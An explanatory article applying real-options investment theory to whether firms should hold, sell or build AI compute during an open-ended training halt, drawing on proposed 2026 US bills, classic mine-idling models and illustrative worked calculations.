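# Holding, selling or building AI capacity during a halt of unknown length: the real-options analysis

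## What an open-ended halt asks of a firm that owns AI capacity

An AI halt is a legal or agreed stop to training the most capable AI models, or to building the data centres that train and run them. Two bills before the United States Congress in 2026 would impose one, and neither sets an end date. A company that owns AI chips and data centres when such a halt begins has to decide whether to hold them, sell them or build more without knowing how long the halt will last. Real-options analysis, a branch of investment economics, deals with decisions that the owner can postpone, that cost money to reverse, and that depend on something nobody yet knows. Economists developed the theory for assets such as mines and ships. The theory is established, but applying it to AI requires illustrative numbers because there is no data yet from a government halt.

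### Training, capacity and the owner's choices

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers repeatedly until its output fits a very large body of data. Inference means running the finished model for users. Frontier training is training at the scale of the most capable models of the day, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. FLOPS measures speed, in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, gives the figures that regulators often have in mind: 10²⁵ FLOP for a run, and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster, a group of chips wired together to work as one machine. Running at full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours.

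Training a frontier model takes more than a warehouse full of fast chips. Slow memory leaves the chips waiting for data, and slow links between them hold up a run that spreads over thousands. For an owner facing a halt, capacity includes the chips, the data centres that house them, the power connections, the contracts to buy more of all these, and the specialist staff who run them. Some of this is easier to sell than the rest, because chips can move to a new owner while a grid connection stays with its site and engineers can resign.

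The owner can hold this capacity, paying to keep it while earning whatever the halt still permits. It can also sell some or all of the capacity, or keep building to have more when training resumes. A large firm might well do all three at once with different assets. Owners' choices also determine the size of the "compute overhang", the computing power that builds up unused during a halt and could suddenly speed progress when it ends. The overhang could be large if most owners hold and build, but much of it may never form if they sell to users whose work the halt permits or stop ordering chips.

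### Fixed dates, conditions and permanent bans

In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the best-known call for a halt. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote this open letter. The signatories wanted laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Six months was the minimum, although people usually remember it as the full length of the pause, so the letter gave an owner of AI capacity no basis for planning on a restart in month seven.

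A halt with a fixed end date is easy for an owner to assess, because it only requires comparing a known wait with a known price. An open-ended halt ends when some condition is met, and some conditions are much harder for an outsider to predict than others. The same findings quote a later appeal, by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Nobody could predict when those conditions would be met, and people could disagree about whether they already had been. For an owner, a permanent ban is closer to a halt with a fixed end date, because it removes the uncertainty. It also removes the value of the banned use, so the owner has to find another use or a buyer for any capacity that served only that purpose.

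### Two bills without an end date

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, announced his data-centre moratorium bill, S. 4214, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). From the day of enactment, it would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data centre. The definition covers any site that develops or operates AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that either can supply 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack or uses liquid cooling.

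Two conditions would have to hold before construction could resume:

- Congress has passed one or more laws that secure federal review and approval of AI products before release, a share of AI's economic gains for workers, and a list of protections around later data centres. These cover electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union jobs.
- One of those laws expressly terminates the moratorium.

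The second condition matters more than the first. If Congress passed everything on the first list but left out the termination clause, construction would stay frozen. And because one Congress cannot bind the next, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium however little of the list had been enacted. An owner estimating when the halt will end therefore has to estimate when Congress will vote to end it.

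AI training could continue under S. 4214. The owner of a finished data centre could keep using it, and its value might rise because no competitor in the country could expand theirs. The owner of a half-built one would be left with an unfinished building and a loan. The bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with new ones would probably count as an upgrade, although courts might have to settle that. The bill also restricts exports of computing hardware, so owners who want to sell would have fewer potential buyers.

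The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict what owners may do with chips they already have. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House a day later. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the pause in the House version would cover systems whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Models already on the market could apparently go on serving users, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports Casar as saying that the bill would not pause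 all AI systems. An owner with many inference customers would therefore have much less to lose than one whose cluster was built for training.

This halt would end through administrative work that outsiders can observe. Congress would have to fund the department, the department would have to hire, and it would presumably publish draft rules before final ones. An owner would learn something from each step about the time remaining. Under the data-centre moratorium, there might be little to see until a bill reached the floor. The difference matters because waiting is worth more when the owner learns from it.

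An owner of AI capacity would still face uncertainty when the halt ended. Roll Call reports that under the new rules firms would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment, so training would resume under a licensing system. Some frontier training might never resume, because the ban on superintelligence is permanent. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems as those that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Casar has also stressed a ban on "precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify a system's own functions. It is unclear to outsiders, and probably to the firms, whether these bans would cover models like those now in service. If they covered many, much of what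 looks like a pause would be a ban. Training in secret would be a poor alternative to holding, selling or building, because the penalties run to 20 years in prison and, for companies, what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither halt was in force at the start of December 2026. The Senate sent both bills to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House sent its version of the superintelligence bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress's two-year term ends. The next Congress begins on 3 January (Saxena 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*), so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce both.

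Support for a halt has grown quickly from a low base. On 1 July, a House committee was about to vote on data-centre energy legislation, with no moratorium under consideration (Siegel and Portuondo, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The November midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and counts over 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Two weeks after the vote, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres, according to the Times Republican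 (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Sanders plans several AI bills for the new year and still wants the superintelligence ban (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

The obstacle is President Donald Trump, who can veto any of this and has long argued that regulation could cost the United States its lead over China. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, which leaves the Democrats about thirty House members and eleven senators short. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), expects an "uphill battle" even with some Republican help. Not all Democrats want a halt, either. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio is preparing a package that deals with electricity costs, water use and secrecy agreements.

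We think neither bill is likely to become law while Trump opposes it, though Sanders thinks Trump can be persuaded and one bad incident could change the odds. A narrower power may be closer to passing. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by a Republican, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a single developer's work on a frontier model in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk". A firm under such an order would face an open-ended halt while its rivals carried on.

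### A one-year example

Suppose a cluster cost its owner $100 million and would sell for $50 million during the halt. The other $50 million is a sunk cost. The owner has lost it whether they hold or sell, so it has no bearing on that choice.

If the owner holds for a year, one of two things happens. Either the halt has ended and the cluster is worth 80, or the halt goes on and the cluster sells for 35. Keeping it costs 5, which the owner pays at the end of the year. Investors require a return of 12% a year, and that discount rate converts later money into its present value, what it is worth today. At 12%, 50 today is worth the same as 56 in a year. Writing *p* for the chance that the halt ends within the year, holding pays if

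80*p* + 35(1 − *p*) − 5 > 56,

which gives *p* > 26/45, or about 58%.

The calculation already contains an option, because an owner who holds the cluster can reconsider in a year and sell it for 35 if the halt is still on. To value this option, compare that owner with one who must decide today whether to sell the cluster or keep it whatever happens, perhaps because a lender or a long lease would rule out a later sale. Suppose the cluster would be worth only 20 to this second owner after a year of continued halt. The option value is how much more the first owner gains than the second can from its best choice today.

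| Chance the halt ends within the year | Sell today | Hold, bound to keep | Hold, free to sell in a year | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40.2 | 46.9 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 45.5 | 50.9 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 50 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 4.0 |
| 85% | 50 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 2.0 |

*All amounts are present values in the same units as the example.*

If the chance of an early end is 50%, the option is worth nothing, because even the free owner does better by selling at once. The bound owner needs a chance of about 68% before holding pays. Between 58% and 68%, holding makes sense only because the owner can change its mind later. The option's value is highest at about 68% and shrinks as an early end becomes nearly certain, because there is little left to learn.

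The threshold is sensitive to what the cluster is worth when training resumes. If a licensing system cut that value from 80 to 70, the chance of resumption needed to justify holding would rise from 58% to 74%. If the halt were certain to last exactly six months, the cluster would be worth about 73 today, assuming the same final value of 80 and half the holding cost, and the owner should not sell it for 50. Under a permanent ban, holding for a year would bring in 35 minus the holding cost, or about 27 in present value, so the owner should sell immediately.

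The price of 50 comes from buyers who are also guessing when the halt will end. If they had the same costs and uses for the cluster as the seller, that price would mean they also put the chance at about 58%, and an owner who held would be betting against their estimate. An owner has better reason to hold when it can use the cluster in ways its buyers can't.

The owner of a finished cluster has already sunk half its cost, but a firm about to spend 100 on a new one can keep all of it by waiting. The same uncertainty that can justify holding existing capacity is therefore a reason to delay building more.

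### The regulator's option to wait

Legislators also have an option, which is easy to confuse with the firm's. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, takes the textbook definition of a real option, a manager's right but not obligation to make an investment, and applies it to government. He argues that regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve until they know more, so a premature AI law has direct effects and also reduces their flexibility. He adds that regulators can still use existing law while they wait, because consumer-protection powers, discrimination law and product recalls apply to AI.

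We think the argument holds only if waiting keeps the regulator's choices open. Sanders and Casar believe it may close them. If a system that escapes control cannot be called back, then waiting is the irreversible step, and a halt preserves the ability to decide later. Rinehart answers that existing tools are robust and that, for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. They disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how much warning there will be, and option theory can't settle that.

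Rinehart remarks in passing that the regulator's flexibility is regulatory uncertainty for companies, which is the important point for the firm. An open-ended halt is an extreme case. The government has used its option to act but kept its option to choose when to end the halt, and the cluster's owner pays for that second option in holding costs.

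## Idling, restarting and scrapping: the standard theory

The owner in the one-year example had one later chance to sell. Owners of real plants can decide every month whether to run a plant, idle it (stop using it but keep it fit to restart), restart it or scrap it. By 1968 economists were studying a version of this problem for ships, asking when an owner should lay up a vessel and when to bring it back. The classic model, from Brennan and Schwartz's *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (1985), is of a mine whose owner watches one fluctuating number, the price of the metal. Researchers still test new methods on the paper's example, a copper mine.

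### The copper mine

Brennan and Schwartz valued a mine with enough copper to produce 10 million pounds a year for 15 years, at an initial cost of 50 cents a pound. The mine earns nothing while idle but still needs upkeep. Closing and reopening it both cost money, and the owner may abandon it at any time. Cortazar, Gravet and Urzua restate the model and reprint the original values in *The Valuation of Multidimensional American Real Options using Computer-based Simulation*.

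| Copper price per pound | Value if running | Value if idle | Running minus idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 4.15 | 4.35 | −0.20 |
| $0.50 | 7.95 | 8.11 | −0.16 |
| $0.60 | 12.52 | 12.49 | 0.03 |
| $0.70 | 17.56 | 17.38 | 0.18 |
| $0.80 | 22.88 | 22.68 | 0.20 |
| $0.90 | 28.38 | 28.18 | 0.20 |

*Mine values in millions of dollars; the last column is simple subtraction.*

The last column stays between -0.20 and 0.20 because switching costs $200,000 each way. If a running mine were worth over $200,000 more than an idle one, the owner of the idle mine would reopen it, so the difference can't grow any further.

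The owner's decisions follow from the same column. At 70 cents, reopening would add $180,000 of value but cost $200,000, so an idle mine stays idle. At 80 cents, reopening is worth the cost, so the restart threshold lies between 70 and 80 cents. Closing at 50 cents would gain the owner only $160,000, but the gain reaches $200,000 by 40 cents, so the idling threshold lies between 40 and 50 cents.

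At 60 cents a pound, copper sells for 10 cents more than it costs to produce, but an idle mine would not reopen. A running mine would keep producing at a loss for a while after the price fell below 50 cents. This happens because switching between running and idle costs money. The switching cost is only about 4% of a year's production costs, but it puts the price at which a mine reopens at least 20 cents above the price at which it shuts down.

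The scrapping threshold is lower than the thresholds for idling and restarting. The owner abandons the mine when its value reaches zero, and with copper at 30 cents an idle mine still has some value because the price might recover. The freedom to stop production adds a lot of value. At 50 cents the flexible mine is worth about $8 million, while a mine that had to produce for 15 years without a break would have a negative value.

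### Why the thresholds are so far apart

Avinash Dixit, an economist at Princeton, generalised the problem in 1989 to any firm that pays to enter a market and pays again to leave it. He treated an idle firm and an active firm as two assets, each of which includes the option to switch to the other. An owner who restarts a plant pays the restart cost and gives up the option to wait, which is valuable if income might soon fall again. An owner who idles a plant risks income recovering before the savings have covered the closing cost. Both owners therefore wait until the expected gain from switching exceeds the switching cost by some margin.

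To see how large the margin is, suppose a plant costs $11 million a year to run and $1 million a year to keep idle, so that idling saves $10 million. Stopping and restarting cost $5 million each, and investors require 12% a year, as before. If the plant's yearly income *P* never changed, the owner would restart an idle plant if *P* was at least $10.6 million, because the extra $0.6 million would cover 12% interest on the $5 million restart cost. The owner would idle a running plant if *P* was below $9.4 million.

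Now let income fluctuate at random, with no trend. Its volatility, the typical size of a year's percentage change, is 20%. Ignoring scrapping for the moment, the two values in millions of dollars are

running plant = *P*/0.12 − 11/0.12 + *B*/*P*²

idle plant = *A* × *P*³ − 1/0.12

The terms with 0.12 are the present values of income and costs that continue forever. *B*/*P*² is the option to idle, which gains value as income falls, and *A* × *P*³ is the option to restart, which gains value as income rises. The powers 3 and −2 are the solutions of β(β − 1) = 2 × 0.12/0.20² = 6, where 0.12 is the discount rate and 0.20 is the volatility.

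At each threshold, the difference between the two values must equal the switching cost, as in the copper table. The difference must also be flat there, because otherwise the owner could do better by moving the threshold slightly. Applying both conditions at both thresholds gives four equations for four unknowns: the two thresholds and the constants *A* and *B*. The table repeats the calculation for other volatilities, and for a plant that costs only $0.5 million to stop or restart.

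| Volatility of income | Switching cost 5: idle below | Switching cost 5: restart above | Switching cost 0.5: idle below | Switching cost 0.5: restart above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 14.1 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| 35% | 6.4 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 12.4 |

*Yearly income in millions of dollars. Illustrative calculation for a plant that does not wear out.*

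Uncertainty matters more than the switching cost in this example. At 20% volatility, the gap between the thresholds is almost six times what it would be with steady income. Cutting the switching cost to a tenth still leaves more than 40% of that gap, so owners hesitate even when restarting is cheap. If an idle plant is expensive to maintain, stopping saves less money, which lowers both thresholds, so the owner idles later and restarts sooner.

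Between the thresholds, whether a plant runs depends on its past. At 20% volatility and an income of 10, a plant that was running keeps running, while an otherwise identical plant that was idle stays idle. Economists call this hysteresis, the persistence of a state after its cause has gone. A temporary slump can shut a plant that stays shut after income has returned to its old level. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) traces the effect to sunk costs specific to the firm, such as setting up distribution, hiring workers, and paying them off when production stops. Hysteresis also explains why firms generally, as Dixit (1992) described in *Investment and Hysteresis*, absorb operating losses for long periods before they leave a market and don't invest as soon as the price covers their costs.

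The result has an exception that matters for AI developers. Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, modelled a firm whose product is research with unpredictable outcomes. As in Dixit's model, the firm waits until it expects more than a bare profit before starting, but it may abandon the project early, sometimes while it still expects a profit. The case for enduring losses is weaker for a research project, which offers only a chance of success, than for a mine, whose ore stays in the ground whether or not anyone digs this year. Frontier training resembles both, so we would not assume that a laboratory would endure losses for as long as a mining company.

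### When idling is not worth it

Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 textbook, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, added idling and scrapping to the entry-and-exit model. The owner of an idle plant pays for maintenance to keep the option of restarting it, and scraps the plant when that option is no longer worth the cost of maintenance.

Suppose the plant in the example has no scrap value and the owner pays the $5 million stopping cost whether the plant is idled or scrapped. At 20% volatility the owner idles the plant when income falls below 7.2 and scraps it below about 6.4. At 35% volatility the scrapping threshold falls to about 3.5, because a recovery from a deep slump is more likely. At 10% volatility an owner who stopped the plant would scrap it immediately and never idle it, because upkeep of $1 million a year would cost more than the small chance of a recovery was worth.

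In the 20% case, the owner would skip the idle stage if the plant would sell for more than about $3.4 million, or if upkeep rose above about $1.4 million with the saving from idling unchanged. Holding a plant in reserve makes sense only if upkeep is low, the plant is worth much less to others than it would be to its owner after a recovery, and a recovery is reasonably likely. The example leaves out ageing, which makes idling harder to justify for AI chips than for copper ore, because chips lose value as newer ones arrive.

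### The test on gold mines

Moel and Tufano's *When are real options exercised?* (1999) is the best-known test of these predictions. It tracks, from 1988 to 1997, the 285 developed North American gold mines that had sufficient data, using news reports and company accounts to identify closures and the reasons companies gave. Of these, 213 mines closed at least once. Companies blamed low gold prices for 86 closures and exhausted ore for 79, and gave no reason for 44. Only 26 mines reopened.

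The overall pattern fits the theory. Gold fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of workable mines shut for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened. When gold fell again, the share reached about 20% by the end of 1997.

Moel and Tufano then estimated the chance that a mine would be open in a given year from the gold price, its volatility, interest rates, the mine's costs and reserves, and whether it had been open the year before. The previous year's state mattered most. With the other variables at their averages, a mine that had been open had a 91.5% chance of being open again, against 16.0% for one that had been closed. Raising the gold price by $10 increased these chances only to 92.8% and 18.3%. Higher production costs made both kinds of mine less likely to be open, and higher fixed costs, which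 they used as a stand-in for upkeep, made both more likely to be open, as the theory predicts.

Option theory predicts that volatility affects managers' decisions, whereas managers who recalculated a project's expected profit every year and closed it when the figure turned negative would ignore volatility. In the data, open mines were more likely to stay open when gold prices were more volatile, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation rise in volatility raised an average mine's chance of staying open from 91.5% to 94.0%. The effect was statistically significant, at the 10% level or better, in all but one version of the estimate. For closed mines, the effect had the predicted sign but was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving volatility out made the model worse at predicting what mines did in 1997, a year Moel and Tufano had excluded from the estimation. We read this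 as fair support for the direction of the theory's predictions and weak support for its exact thresholds.

They also could not measure the costs of closing and reopening, so they used two substitutes, the original cost of the mine and whether it was underground. Neither had a detectable effect. The strong persistence in the data is consistent with switching costs.

Some of the persistence could have come from how owners label their mines. American rules apparently require a firm to restore the site once it declares a mine abandoned, so owners have a reason to call a mine they have given up on "closed". Moel and Tufano's results hardly changed when they removed 46 mines that still had ore but had produced nothing for at least two years.

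### What the theory missed about larger firms

In Brennan and Schwartz's model, an owner decides about each mine separately, but in the gold study, owners' decisions about a mine also depended on their other mines. A mine was more likely to stay open if its owner had other mines, and more likely still if those mines had low costs. An open mine had a 96.2% chance of staying open when the other mines' costs were at the sample average, and a 92.6% chance when those costs were one standard deviation higher.

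The gap between firms with one mine and firms with several was much larger, at 37.3% against 65.0% for mines open the year before. Both figures are well below the 91.5% for open mines in general, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. The effects also weakened when Moel and Tufano allowed for fixed differences between firms.

Shared mills or refineries would be consistent with the theory, but they do not seem to explain the pattern, because the costs of a firm's mines in the same state mattered no more than those of its mines elsewhere. Moel and Tufano suspect that the cause is how firms allocate money internally, with profits from elsewhere letting managers put off closures and layoffs they dislike. Joint ownership and having a head office in the same state or country as the mine made no measurable difference. The journal version, *When Are Real Options Exercised?* (2002),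 uses the same 285 mines and keeps both main conclusions, that the option model is useful for describing the decisions and that features of the firm also affect them.

If AI companies behave the same way, a large firm with profitable search or retail businesses would hold idle capacity longer than a neocloud, a company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. It might do so even if the two had identical chips and the same expectations about the halt.

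### When a law stops the plant

Moel and Tufano studied closures that owners chose. They excluded the few that followed floods, strikes or environmental trouble, which are more like a legal halt. The owner of an idle copper mine can reopen it the day after the price passes the restart threshold. Under a halt on frontier training, the owner of a cluster could not resume training until the law changed, however high the price. Demand for new models might even be at its highest during the halt, because nobody else could train them either.

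A halt removes much of the value of waiting, because the owner can't restart until it ends. In the example, greater volatility raises the value of an idle plant because its owner can restart when income is high and stay shut when it is low. A legislature chooses when to end a halt for its own reasons, and the owner gets whatever the capacity is worth by then. The owner can still decide when to sell or scrap, and can decline to restart when the halt is over.

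The models also assume that the price moves gradually, so an owner who plans to scrap a plant at some low price can do so at almost exactly that price. But the legal status of AI training would change in single steps, such as a vote or a signed rule. Buyers would read the same news, so an owner who meant to sell once the outlook worsened could find that the resale price had already dropped. Between steps there might be little to learn for months. The owner therefore needs a rule based on the chance that the halt ends in a given year, which the copper mine model doesn't include, rather than a price threshold.

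That chance is also harder to estimate. Brennan and Schwartz could value the mine by matching it with a portfolio of traded claims, so they did not need to forecast the copper price. There is no deep market in claims on when an AI halt will end, so an owner has to rely on judgement about politics, and two well-informed owners could reasonably reach estimates that differ by a factor of two or more.

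The older theory still applies to some of the owner's decisions. If a halt permits inference, income from it will fluctuate, and the owner can run, idle or restart that work as a mine owner would. The theory also applies when the halt ends, because the owner can then choose whether to resume training. A firm that had let its engineers go and given up its power contracts would have to pay to restart, so it would want expected income to exceed running costs by a comfortable margin first.

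## A rule for holding or selling when the end date is unknown

During a halt, the copper price is replaced by the ending rate, λ, which is the chance that the halt ends at any given moment, expressed as a rate per year. The simplest assumption is that λ is constant, so a halt that has lasted two years is as likely to end in the next month as one that began yesterday. The expected remaining duration is then always 1/λ years. If λ is 1, the expected wait is one year, but the chance that the halt ends within that year is only 63%, because a few very long halts pull the average up.

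### Deriving the rule

The resumption value, R, is what the capacity would be worth to its owner if the halt ended today. The resale value, S, is what it would sell for today, during the halt. Interim earnings, y, are the yearly income from uses that the halt permits, such as inference for existing customers. All three shrink at the obsolescence rate, δ, as newer chips arrive. The holding cost, m, covers space, power, maintenance, insurance and minimum contract payments. It stays constant, because the rent doesn't fall as the chips age. The discount rate is r.

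Suppose the owner waits for a short time *h*, measured in years, and then decides again. It earns *yh* and pays *mh*. With probability λ*h* the halt ends, and the owner has something worth R instead of S. If the halt goes on, the owner can still sell, but the price has dropped by δS*h*, and the owner has missed the return of rS*h* that the money from a sale would have earned. Altogether, waiting beats selling now by

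*h* × [λ(R − S) + y − m − δS − rS].

The owner should therefore hold as long as

λ(R − S) + y > m + (r + δ)S.

The left side is the yearly benefit of waiting. R − S is the gain from still owning the capacity when the halt ends, λ is the chance per year that it ends, and y is the yearly income until then. The right side is the yearly cost of waiting, made up of upkeep, the return forgone on the sale price, and the fall in that price. The rule does not depend on what the owner originally paid.

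If λ is constant, an owner deciding whether to hold or sell needs to look only one moment ahead. R, S and y shrink together while m does not, so once waiting costs more in a month than it brings in, it will do so in every later month too.

Rearranging the inequality gives the lowest ending rate at which holding pays:

λ\* = [m + (r + δ)S − y] / (R − S).

An owner whose λ is above that level starts by holding. If the halt drags on, the owner sells after *t*\* years, when the shrinking benefit has fallen to the level of the cost:

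*t*\* = (1/δ) × ln{[λ(R − S) + y − (r + δ)S] / m}.

### A worked case

As an illustration, a cluster that was built for training and earns nothing during the halt might have R = 100, S = 50, m = 10 and y = 0, in millions of dollars, with r at 12% and δ at 30% a year.

Waiting costs 31 a year, which is 10 in upkeep plus 42% of 50. The owner gains 50 if the halt ends. The owner therefore holds if λ is above 31/50 = 0.62, which means the halt is expected to last less than about 19 months.

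If λ is 1, the owner holds at first, because the cluster is worth about 61.5 to the owner and a sale would bring 50. If the halt continues, the owner sells after about 3.5 years. The expected remaining duration is still one year, but by then R has shrunk to 34 and S to 17, while upkeep still costs 10 a year. Only about 3% of halts with this ending rate would last that long.

| Case | Holds if expected duration is under | Holds if a known end date is closer than | With λ = 1, sells after |
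|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 19 months | 14 months | 3.5 years |
| Holding cost 5 | 23 months | 16 months | 5.9 years |
| Holding cost 20 | 15 months | 11 months | 1.2 years |
| Interim earnings 10 | 29 months | 18 months | 4.5 years |
| Obsolescence 15% | 26 months | 19 months | 8.6 years |
| Obsolescence 50% | 15 months | 10 months | 1.3 years |
| Resumption value 80 | 12 months | 9 months | at once |
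| Resale value 35 | 32 months | 20 months | 5.4 years |

*Illustrative calculation. Each row changes one number in the worked case.*

Doubling the holding cost moves the decision about as far as raising obsolescence from 30% to 50% a year. Obsolescence does limited harm to a holder because the falling price affects only the half of the cluster's value that the owner could still sell. Obsolescence has a stronger effect on how long the owner keeps holding. With obsolescence at 15% a year, an owner with a λ of 1 would hold for more than eight years.

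Earnings matter most to owners whose chips have other uses. An owner who could earn more than 31 a year from permitted work would hold at first even if it were sure the halt would never end, because that work alone would justify keeping the chips.

### Why an unknown end date favours holding

If the end date were known, the owner in the worked case would hold only if it were less than about 14 months away. If it were unknown, the owner would hold only if the halt's expected duration were under 19 months, so the uncertainty raises the threshold by about five months.

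An example with two possible end dates shows why. If the halt will certainly end in 14 months, keeping the cluster until then is worth 50.4 in present value, barely more than selling. If the halt is equally likely to end after two months or 26, the average is still 14 months, but keeping the cluster is worth 56.4 on average. An end after two months would make the cluster worth 91.6, which is 41 more than in the certain case, while an end after 26 months would make it worth 21.2, only 29 less.

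The two differences are unequal because discounting and obsolescence take a percentage of whatever value is left. Each month of delay therefore removes less value than the month before, so moving the end date a year earlier adds more value than moving it a year later removes. This holds even for an owner who has promised never to sell.

An owner who is free to sell does even better. If the halt is still on after two months, the owner knows it will last another two years and can sell immediately, which raises the average value to 68.3.

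Both effects raise the threshold for holding in the worked case. If owners who chose to hold had to keep the cluster until the halt ended, they would hold when the expected duration was under about 17 months, three months more than with a known end date. The freedom to sell later adds another two months.

The halt in the superintelligence bill would end in observable steps, so it falls somewhere in between. Suppose there are two steps of equal expected length, each with a constant chance of completion. The owner would then hold if the total expected duration was under about 16 or 17 months. Adding steps makes the total time more predictable, which moves the threshold towards the 14 months that applies when the end date is known.

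Decision-makers may not value an uncertain date as this arithmetic implies. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, studied choices in which the prize is fixed and the payment date is random. Anyone who discounts future satisfaction at a constant rate and maximises its expected value should prefer the random date to a certain payment on the average date. In their experiment, which paid real rewards, almost all subjects violated this prediction. Managers who share this dislike of random dates will sell earlier than the rule implies. Shareholders could reasonably object, since for them the date affects only how much money they receive and when.

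### A halt that may never end

Expected duration is not useful if the halt could become permanent, because any chance of that makes the average infinite, even if development will probably resume next year. An owner instead needs to estimate how soon the halt will be either lifted or made permanent, and the probability that it will be lifted.

Let μ be the yearly chance that the halt becomes permanent, and let P be what the capacity would fetch just afterwards. The rule becomes

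λ(R − S) + y > m + (r + δ)S + μ(S − P).

If a permanent ban left the resale price unchanged, so that P equalled S, then μ would drop out, because the owner could wait for the ban to be announced and still sell at the same price. But part of today's price probably reflects buyers' own hopes of training, and a permanent ban would end those hopes. In the table below, P is 20.

| Probability that development ever resumes | Holds if the expected wait for a decision is under |
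|---|---|
| 100% | 19 months |
| 80% | 13 months |
| 60% | 7 months |
| 50% | 4 months |
| 37.5% or less | never holds |

*Illustrative calculation, with the other numbers as in the worked case. The expected wait is 1/(λ + μ) years.*

If the chance of getting 100 rather than 20 is below 37.5%, the expected value is less than the 50 the owner could get today, so a quick decision doesn't help. Above that level, the chance of a permanent ban still makes the owner sell sooner. With λ at 0.8 and μ at 0.2, the expected wait for a decision is one year, the same as the expected duration in the earlier case with λ at 1, but the owner would sell after about ten months instead of 3.5 years.

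Resumption might also leave the owner with less than it had before. If the superintelligence bill's licensing system lowered R to 80, the longest acceptable expected duration would fall from 19 months to 12. A delay in licensing would also lower R. If the owner had to wait six months for a licence after the halt ended, paying to keep the cluster while it aged, R would be about 76, and the owner should hold only if the expected duration of the halt is under about ten months. Subtracting the six months from 19 would give 13, which is too long.

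Licensing could also divide the industry into buyers and sellers. A firm that thinks it has an even chance of a licence, and could sell for 50 if refused, should use an R of 75 in the rule. A firm certain of a licence would use 100, so it might sensibly buy the first firm's chips even if both expected the halt to end on the same day.

### When the owner does not know the ending rate

No owner will know λ, but the longer a halt lasts, the more likely it is to be the slow kind.

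Suppose the owner's uncertainty about λ follows a gamma distribution, a standard choice for an unknown positive rate, with shape 2 and rate one year. This is about as informative as having seen two earlier halts that lasted one year in total. The owner's average estimate of λ starts at 2 per year. If the halt is still on after *t* years, the estimate will have fallen to 2/(1 + *t*), which is 1.33 after six months and 1 after a year.

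At the start, the uncertain owner expects the halt to last one year, as would an owner who knew that λ was 1. (Dividing one year by the average rate of 2 would wrongly suggest six months, because low rates count for more in an average of durations than in an average of rates.) As the halt continues, the owner who knows that λ is 1 always expects another year, but the uncertain owner expects one year plus however long the halt has already lasted. After 20 months, the uncertain owner expects another 32 months.

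The uncertain owner sells after about 20 months. The rule still applies with the average estimate of λ in place of the known rate, because the estimate can only fall while the halt continues. By month 20 it has fallen to 0.75, while the lowest rate that justifies holding has risen from 0.62 to 0.75 because the cluster has aged and upkeep has not become cheaper. An owner who expected the same duration on the first day but knew that λ was 1 would have waited until month 43.

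Firms in research races face a similar problem. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models competitors who do not know how easy an innovation will be. The longer they go without success, the more pessimistic they become, so they cut spending and may leave the race.

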